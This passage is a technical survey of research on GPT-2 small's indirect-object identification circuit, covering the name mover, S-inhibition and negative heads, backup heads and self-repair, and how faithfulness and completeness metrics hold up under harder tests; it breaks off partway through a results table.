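Wang and colleagues discovered the heads in reverse order, starting at the output. Using sentences with three unrelated names, they path-patched each head's direct connection to the logits, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 sharply increased it.

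This shows that the five heads matter, but it doesn't show what they do. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at where the first three heads attend. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the correct name. The more a head attends to a name, the more it writes in the direction of that name's logit (the correlation is above 0.81).

To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. A head succeeded if the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers succeeded for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of their output reversed, the negative name movers succeeded for 98% of names, compared with 12% for an average head.

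Wang and colleagues next looked for why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". They had already shown that the heads' values serve to copy. The key at "Mary" probably doesn't explain the difference, because attention can't read from later positions and nothing has been repeated by then. They therefore examined the query at the final "to". When they patched the paths from earlier heads to this query, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. These are the S-inhibition heads, and on average they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

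Patching the values of the S-inhibition heads led back to four more heads, all active at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John", and the other two, the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went". Patching the keys of the induction heads then led to the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

These six heads behave the same way on text without grammar. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other head in the model did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest at attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three strongest at attending to the earlier occurrence itself.

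The evidence is weaker for the other three early heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues included them because these heads affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and call them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread over several tokens. Head 5.8, for example, gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention, and 0.10 did not stand out as a duplicate token head on the random tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three amplify the signal from the other early heads.

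### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers attend less to "John" in two ways. A *token signal* would carry the name, so the name movers would attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. A *position signal* would carry the location of the first "John", so they would attend less to that location whatever name is there.

In normal sentences the two signals always agree. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on an altered sentence. The table shows the six cases, with the names shortened. In the original, the repeated name is John and comes second.

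| Names in the sentence that supplies the output | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna, Tom … Tom | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Anna, Tom … Anna | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

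In the fourth row the token signal still says "John" is the name to avoid, but the position signal points to where "Mary" is in the original sentence. The result is negative, so the model now prefers "John", and position outweighs the name. A simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. This is the closest the account comes to a formula for the logits, but the two coefficients are fitted to the results. Nothing in the circuit's description predicts them.

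The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with output from sentences where the positions differed, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the amount it dropped when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that drop. By this test the name's identity hardly matters, although *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes duplicate token heads as passing on both the identity and the position. The S-inhibition heads can presumably get the token signal without these heads, since they attend directly to the second "John".

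Replacing the output of a few heads can change the model's answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested this on 2,048 pairs of prompts. For each of the 16,384 possible subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, they replaced the heads' output on one prompt with their output on the other. No single head or pair of heads reliably changed the answer to the other prompt's answer, but a set of three did. The rest of the model was still running, so this does not mean that three heads can do the task by themselves. In each of five other models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed, two heads were enough.

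### What the position signal refers to

Wang and colleagues did not determine what the position signal consists of, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. To test this, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on sentences with a longer opening, which moves every name but keeps that distance the same. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). This rules out absolute position but does not show that the signal is distance.

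Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large stock. They applied it to the attention output of layer 5, where three of the four induction heads are, and removed the features one at a time. Three features had a noticeable effect on the logit difference. All three were active on repeated words that had earlier come just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal indicates which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

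They then tested the idea without the autoencoder by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one test, the replacement came from sentences with different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The repeated name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. In the other test, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and the model kept just 43%.

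The first result is strong evidence against distance as the cue, because the extra text changed the distance. The second shows that the word "and" matters, though the remaining 43% suggests that it is not the only cue. Neither test altered the duplicate token heads (layers 0 and 3), so these heads may signal position in another way.

The signal is equally simple when it leaves the S-inhibition heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, split the matrix that determines what a head writes into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. In each S-inhibition head, one component matched the input of name mover 9.9 far better than the others. They then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with points along its component's direction. Towards one end, 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and towards the other it avoided the second, regardless of which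 name was repeated. A single number is therefore enough to determine which name 9.9 avoids, and that number contains no information about the names themselves.

In these sentences, the first name always comes before "and" and the second comes after it, so "first or second" is equivalent to "before or after *and*". But the model may not treat the two name orders symmetrically. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features for one sentence in each order. Both circuits agreed closely with the head-level circuit, but they differed from each other in ways that a single circuit for both orders does not show.

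### Parts that the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their tests of the circuit, so the 26 heads do the task only with every MLP in the model also running. When they removed the MLPs one at a time, only the first had a large effect. Without it, the model ranked the repeated name above the correct one. This layer probably acts as part of the embedding, since later heads seem to read a word's identity from the layer's output. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that after further training on the sentence task, the first MLP was still the only one that contributed significantly on its own.

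When Wang and colleagues removed the other eleven MLPs together, the average logit difference fell from about 3.5 to −1.1, so these MLPs can't be dismissed as irrelevant. They might share a job that still gets done when any one of them is missing, or removing them all might disturb the residual stream so much that the heads stop working. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Even the "direct" paths in path patching can run through MLPs, because the method excludes only paths through other attention heads.

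The circuit also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Franco and Crovella's method offers some clues. When a head attends strongly to a token, the method finds the few directions that account for the match between query and key, then measures how much each earlier head wrote along them. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, consistently used about six of its 64 directions. Head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave"), feeds both 8.6 and the previous token head 4.11. Another active head, 4.3, attends to the final preposition and the word before it. Neither 2.8 nor 4.3 is in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

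When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, their trace included 69% of the heads it should have found according to Wang and colleagues, and 52% of the heads in the trace were in the original circuit. Wang and colleagues may have missed some of the extra heads. Others may appear because the method counts anything that affects where a head attends, even if it has little effect on the choice between the two names. Franco and Crovella also left out MLPs, but the more recent *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) includes them among the possible causes when it traces why a head attends to a particular token.

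A third gap is how the induction heads, which normally continue a sequence, come to supply a pointer. Wang and colleagues did not investigate this, and the findings about "and" describe what the pointer contains but not how the heads compute it. Kissane and colleagues did find a likely reason why the circuit contains head 5.5 but not 5.1, another induction head in the same layer. On random text, 5.5 gives about 0.7 of its attention to the expected token when just one token has been repeated. Head 5.1 gives it less than 0.3, and exceeds 0.7 only when a longer sequence has been repeated. In the Mary and John sentence, only a single token matches, because the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma.

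### Negative heads and copy suppression

The negative name movers are the oddest part of the circuit because they reduce the model's preference for the correct name. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit without the model's other heads, removing these heads (10.7 and 11.10) raised the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.1. They speculated that the heads make the model's predictions less confident because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

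In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They found that when the model is about to repeat an earlier word, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely, which they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

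In the sentence task, the same mechanism acts on a correct prediction. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower the model's prediction of it. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing what the name movers send to the negative heads with their output for three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the sentence's two names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. They therefore oppose the indirect object here because the model copies it from earlier in the sentence, not because they specialise in finding and opposing indirect objects.

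The weights of head 10.7 fit this description across most of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. When McDougall and colleagues used a prediction of one token as the head's query, that same token was the best match in 95.7% of cases. After they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

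That figure depends on the measure used. It falls to 45% if the measure is the size of the change in loss on each token. The same procedure preserves more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score well above zero does not by itself show copy suppression. In a stricter test, where the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the model predicted each word in the text, the figure was 25%. It rose to 61% when McDougall and colleagues included related words such as plurals and fitted two constants for each token. Copy suppression is probably the head's main job, but the head also responds to something in the stream besides the predicted word, and they could not identify what.

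It is less clear why such heads form. Removing the direct effect of 10.7 changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, as the hedging theory predicts. But the head could also have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, with better calibration as a side effect. A third theory is that negative heads could cancel GPT-2 small's tendency to predict the current word again, which comes from using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. However, this would not explain why negative heads also occur in models with two separate matrices. McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves, so its benefit shows up only in the average.

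In some other models, heads of this kind help with the sentence task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, and found one active negative head, which lowers the logit of the repeated name. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads in much the same arrangement, although the smallest model did not use duplicate token heads. Pythia already predicts both names strongly when its copy suppression heads act, and these heads lower the logit of the name that has occurred more often. Because that name is the wrong answer, the mechanism increases the logit difference in Pythia,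 while in GPT-2 small it reduces it.

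## Backup heads and self-repair

In GPT-2 small, the three name movers copy the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed other heads of the same kind, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path-patching search on the altered model, heads that had barely affected the logits before were now the main contributors. They called eight of these the backup name mover heads. Later researchers use the term self-repair for the general phenomenon, in which one part of a network is ablated and later parts change in ways that compensate for the loss.

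The list of eight backup heads depends partly on choices Wang and colleagues made. They left out some S-inhibition heads that also contributed directly to the logits after the ablation, because those heads already had a role. Of the other heads, they kept those with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They report that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

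Before the ablation, only four of the eight resemble name movers.

| Heads | Attend to | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mainly "Mary" | mainly "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | both names |
| 11.2 | more to the first "John" | mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | "John" |

The label "backup" also covers two situations. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so ablating the name movers cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. If their effect on the logits grows, the cause must come later, in the MLPs or in the rescaling before the unembedding. The other six backup heads can change their behaviour, because they read a stream that lacks the output of 9.6 and 9.9.

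### Dropout as the original explanation

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. A network trained this way cannot depend on any single part always working, so it would plausibly develop backups.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. On one prompt, for example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs also compensated, because they normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction and lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the prediction was missing. In the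 middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but finding out would require training a copy of that model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair in ordinary text when they ablated single heads in several families of models, including Pythia, which was also trained without dropout. They measured repair using a head's direct effect, the amount the head itself contributes to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in late layers showed some repair on average, but it was rarely complete and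 varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others removing the head raised the logit of the correct token.

A later result suggests that dropout may work against a form of compensation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in normal operation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, and cancelled more when the previous layer wrote more. Removing a layer in such a model should also remove the correction that follows it, which would look like self-repair. The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this to the dropout in both designs. They measured only whole layers, so single heads in GPT-2 small may still oppose earlier heads.

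### Rescaling before the unembedding

Some self-repair happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. In GPT-2 small, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and whatever remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the average logit, and a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed. If the rest of the stream is then scaled up by 2%, the logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79 above the average. It has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has changed its output.

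Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for attention heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Attention and the MLP in the same layer run in parallel in these models, so only LayerNorm comes after those heads. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This average covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head has its largest direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda limited the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. They advise reading the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise share.

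LayerNorm can't explain much of the self-repair in the sentence task, because the task is measured by the difference between two logits, and scaling up the residual stream only multiplies whatever difference is left. If ablating the name movers removed half of the logit difference, LayerNorm would have to scale up the rest of the stream by a factor of about 1.9 to restore the difference to 95% of its original value. Removing a single head typically increases the scale by only a few per cent.

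### Less suppression and more copying

The negative name movers explain part of the effect better, because they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that ablating the name movers changed one of these heads, 10.7, from lowering the logit difference to slightly raising it.

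Rushing and Nanda found neurons that act in a similar way in the last MLP of several models. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. On a given token, a few neurons often did much of the compensation, but which neurons did so varied across prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

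The backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate in a different way. McDougall and colleagues combined the weights that determine what the name movers write with the weights that determine where later heads attend. They found that when a name mover copies a name, the backups attend less to that name and the negative heads attend more to it. Without the name movers, the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy her name.

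It is still unclear what the backups detect in the name movers' output, but it must be something other than the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the change that the ablation caused in the backups' input, most backups compensated about as much as before.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general reason why backup heads exist, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer may refine a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. On this view, the stream contains a signal that a name is needed, the first capable head supplies the name, and its output indicates to later heads that the name has been supplied. If that head is missing, the signal is still there for the next one. When they gave the backups the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports this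 view. The hypothesis doesn't cover the whole circuit, though. Previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups, perhaps because they are needed on almost every text.

None of this explains why training would produce protection against damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks a part, so networks that can cope with the loss do better. Rushing and Nanda think much self-repair may be a by-product of mechanisms with other purposes, as the repair from LayerNorm clearly is.

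### Finding backups by removing the name movers first

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to repeat their search after the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method. Someone first supplies a set of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by

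growth = size of the effect without the name movers − size of the effect with them.

The size of an effect is calculated from the changes in all the logits. If ablating a head changes the logit of token i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token probability pᵢ, the size is

Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. A change that shifts every logit equally has size zero, because it leaves the probabilities as they were. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

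Gong and colleagues proved that some methods cannot find a backup without this second step. Their proof uses a model whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b]w,

where w is a fixed pattern of logits that favours the right answer. The number q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not. The activity of the backup is b, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the backup is ablated. A second, irrelevant head is equally active but does not appear in the formula.

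With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect. Ablating the irrelevant head also has no effect. The same is true of small changes in either head's activity, so gradient methods, which estimate importance from small changes, give both heads the same score. Any score based on a single head's activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore rate the two heads equally. With q = 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

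The backup heads in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant before the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured a margin (the logit difference) of 2.57 on their sentences, and it fell by only 0.28 when they removed the name movers. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the margin before the removal and 1.68 after it. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each group alone, so the effects are not additive.

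Gong and colleagues compared methods by how well each ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | Measured with the name movers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | present | 0.603 |
| Best of the gradient methods | present | 0.665 |
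| Size of effect after removal | absent | 0.758 |
| Growth | present and absent | 0.941 |
| Growth, with LayerNorm's scale held fixed | present and absent | 0.983 |

Comparing the results with and without the name movers clearly helps. Which heads are removed also matters. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, the damage was similar but the score was only about 0.40. LayerNorm plays a minor part here, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth when its scale was fixed (last row).

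Although the ranking scored 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups are among its top eight heads, and six are among its top 20. Most of the backups can also be found without removing the name movers. In the intact model, a ranking by how closely each head's activity rises and falls with that of the name movers scored 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only scores that consider one head at a time.

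Gong and colleagues then tested whether the eight highest-ranked heads are responsible for the repair. They removed the name movers while holding these eight heads at their normal output, so that the eight could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups instead. Some heads outside the original list therefore seem to contribute to the repair.

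They also added the eight heads to a circuit without backups and tested its completeness, meaning whether it still matches the model after the same parts are removed from both. Their incompleteness score is the gap between how much removing the name movers changes the circuit's margin and how much it changes the model's. The score was 0.47 without backups, 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues documented, and 0.24 with the eight highest-ranked heads.

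The improvement from 0.30 to 0.24 is weak evidence that the new list is better, because ranking heads only by the size of their effect after removal gave an even lower score, 0.18. That method is much worse at finding the documented backups. It tends to select any head with a large effect, and such heads can close the gap without functioning as backups. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with each set of eight and compared the margin with the result of removing the documented backups. Their selection was modestly closer than a random one, differing by 0.99 rather than 1.24. It did better when they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

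### A switch or a constant opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that backup heads do not switch on when another head fails, although their name suggests they do. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a head that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

They therefore varied the input gradually. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that account for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer when it judges statements true or false. They set these neurons to their normal values, to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and to points in between. On this scale λ is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. The contribution of a later part was close to a straight line,

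contribution = c + γλ,

with a constant c and slope γ for each part. A switch would instead produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative, which means that they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at settings left out of the fit, depending on the model. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is compatible with the higher figure from Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shrink the stream as deleting it does.

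Ahmad and colleagues also applied the test to the sentence circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed a straight line with a negative slope. This is consistent with the measurements of Gong and colleagues, who found that the backups' contribution rose step by step as they removed more of the name movers. On this account, the name movers suppress the backups in every normal run, and an ablation only removes that suppression. The three heads that did not fit may work differently, and a good straight-line fit does not rule out other smooth curves.

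### Whether backups belong to the algorithm

Wang and colleagues counted the backups as part of the circuit because they thought an explanation should include every mechanism that can produce the behaviour, even if one of them would be enough. This matters when trying to remove a behaviour from a model. Someone who knew only about the three name movers could delete them and find 95% of the logit difference still there. The redundant circles in some addition networks create the same difficulty.

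There is also a good case for leaving the backups out. An algorithm describes how a network gets from its input to its output, and a part that does nothing on any input is not a step in that process. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a network into a state that no input could produce, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Including every part that could step in also makes it hard to know where to stop, because the list would depend on which ablations someone has tried. Negative head 11.10, for example, often backs up the earlier negative head, 10.7, by suppressing more when 10.7 is missing.

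McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether responsibility for the answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the parts that would replace that layer. They suggest approaching it with actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event. In a standard example from that field, two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later. Most people would still say that only the first stone broke the bottle. By this reasoning, the name movers produce "Mary" and a dormant backup contributes nothing, even though ablating the name movers makes little difference.

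The example fits GPT-2 small only loosely, because the model's backup heads are already active when it is intact. They contribute 0.57 to a margin of 2.57, so even an account limited to normal operation has reason to include them as a group. Rushing and Nanda also report that on more varied text the backups sometimes copy names with nothing ablated. They are backups only in relation to this task, and a description of their role in the whole model would list them among the heads that copy names.

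Predicting what happens when the name movers are removed requires knowing about the increase from 0.57 to 1.68, though predicting how the intact model completes a sentence does not. An explanation that lists the backup heads but omits how their output depends on the name movers would get the effect of the removal wrong.

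## How the indirect-object circuit fares under harder tests

Wang and colleagues judged their 26 heads by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three criteria compare average logit differences. F(C) is the average when only the heads in C run normally and all the others are mean-ablated. F(M) is the average for the whole model, 3.56, and F(M∖K) is the average when only the heads in a set K are ablated.

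### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, A and B, joined by an OR, so that the logit difference is 3 if either chain works and 0 if neither does. Chain A alone scores 3, the same as the model. The omission shows up only if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model. Without the heads of chain A, a circuit that consisted only of A scores 0, but the model still has B and scores 3. Completeness therefore requires

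|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every subset K of the circuit. This quantity is the incompleteness score.

Minimality guards against heads that make no difference. It isn't enough to remove one head and look for a change, because in a circuit with both chains, B would cover for any head missing from A. Once B is gone, though, removing a single head from A lowers the score from 3 to 0. A circuit is therefore minimal if, for each head v, there is some set K of other heads for which

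|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large.

Minimality requires only one suitable K for each head, and Wang and colleagues found one for all 26 heads, though some passed only narrowly. With the other two duplicate token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 changed the logit difference by 1.30. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the original. Because the score is an absolute value, a head can also pass when its effect is the opposite of the one expected. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the third, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

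Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores were small. Then they searched for subsets with high scores by adding one head at a time, and the score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (by coincidence, the same percentage as the faithfulness result). One of these subsets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The others are similar mixtures, so it is hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

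"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so it is at least as faithful as the full circuit. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference by almost 1, but leaving out the other heads lowers it again, so the omissions partly cancel. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that this circuit is incomplete, which favours the 26-head circuit. When the subsets were chosen by deliberate search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

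### How the score changes with the test

The 87% figure comes from one particular test, in which Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, kept each circuit head only at its own token position, and calculated the mean outputs from about seven sentences per template. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports how changing these choices affects the share of the logit difference.

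| Change to the test | Effect on the share kept |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use outputs from another sentence instead of mean outputs | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which heads belong to the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

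The circuit scores below 0% or above 100%, depending on the combination. The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' proposal ablates connections and distinguishes between token positions, and the circuit's median score on it is well over 100%. The circuit therefore prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so the connections outside it, taken together, must normally weaken the model's preference for that name.

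The last row of the table depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit keeps 100% of the average. But it keeps 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides such deviations. The middle half of the single-sentence percentages can span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference is close to zero there.

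A tiny transformer compiled from a known program suggests that there may be no true score for these measurements to approximate. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. Setting the connection to zero removes this information and breaks the program, but replacing its content with that from another input of the same length changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though we know exactly how the network works.

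The sentence task involves the same kind of choice. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads only need to determine which name. Explaining why the model outputs a name at all would require zero ablation and probably a larger circuit.

### The worst sentences for the circuit

An average of 87% says little about the sentences on which the circuit does worst. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for those sentences. They compared the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

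Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. It is zero if the two agree completely. Otherwise it is the average logarithm of the ratio between them, so a divergence of 0.59 means that the probabilities typically differ by a factor of 1.8.

One test paired each of 1,000 sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences, which supplied the outputs for everything outside the circuit. When each replacement had the same place and object as the original and differed only in its names, the average divergence over the million pairs was 0.59. The divergence was below 2.5 for 99% of pairs but reached 8.83, which means that probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 6,800 in the worst case.

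One of the worst cases is a sentence about Brandon and Rachel having fun at a garden, which breaks off after "Rachel gave a kiss to". The model's top prediction was "Brandon", but the circuit favored "Rachel" by a wide margin, although the replacement sentence contained neither name. The sentence is typical for this task, and predicting the repeated name is exactly the mistake the circuit is supposed to prevent.

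When the replacement could also have a different place and object, the divergence was much larger, averaging 5.15 and reaching 14.64. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the circuit's top prediction was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by arguing that the proposed mechanism finds names, detects repetition and suppresses a name, none of which should depend on the place or the object. Their criticism is fair if the circuit is meant to explain the choice between two names. It is less fair when it rests on the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens, which Wang and colleagues never set out to explain.

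The circuit did especially badly on sentences with a kiss or a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They did not identify any such parts, and the worst pair involves a basketball. Still, their data contained only eight objects, and the circuit's performance varied considerably among them.

The same paper gives a formula for how many random sentences such a test needs. About 1,050 are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the divergence for 99% of inputs. That bound does not cover the remaining 1%, which matters because GPT-2 small gets about 1% of the sentences wrong.

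### Whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors

An explanation of how a model chooses between two names should also cover its wrong choices. To test this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences and found 884 on which the model scored the repeated name above the correct one. They then measured how often a circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for these errors and for a sample of 10,000 correct answers.

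Besides the 26 heads, they tested circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three try to match the model's whole output distribution, whether or not the model's answer is correct. The table shows the results under mean ablation. Its last column covers only correct answers that were about as close to a tie as the model's errors.

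| Circuit | Size | Agreement on errors | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on close correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 15.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% |
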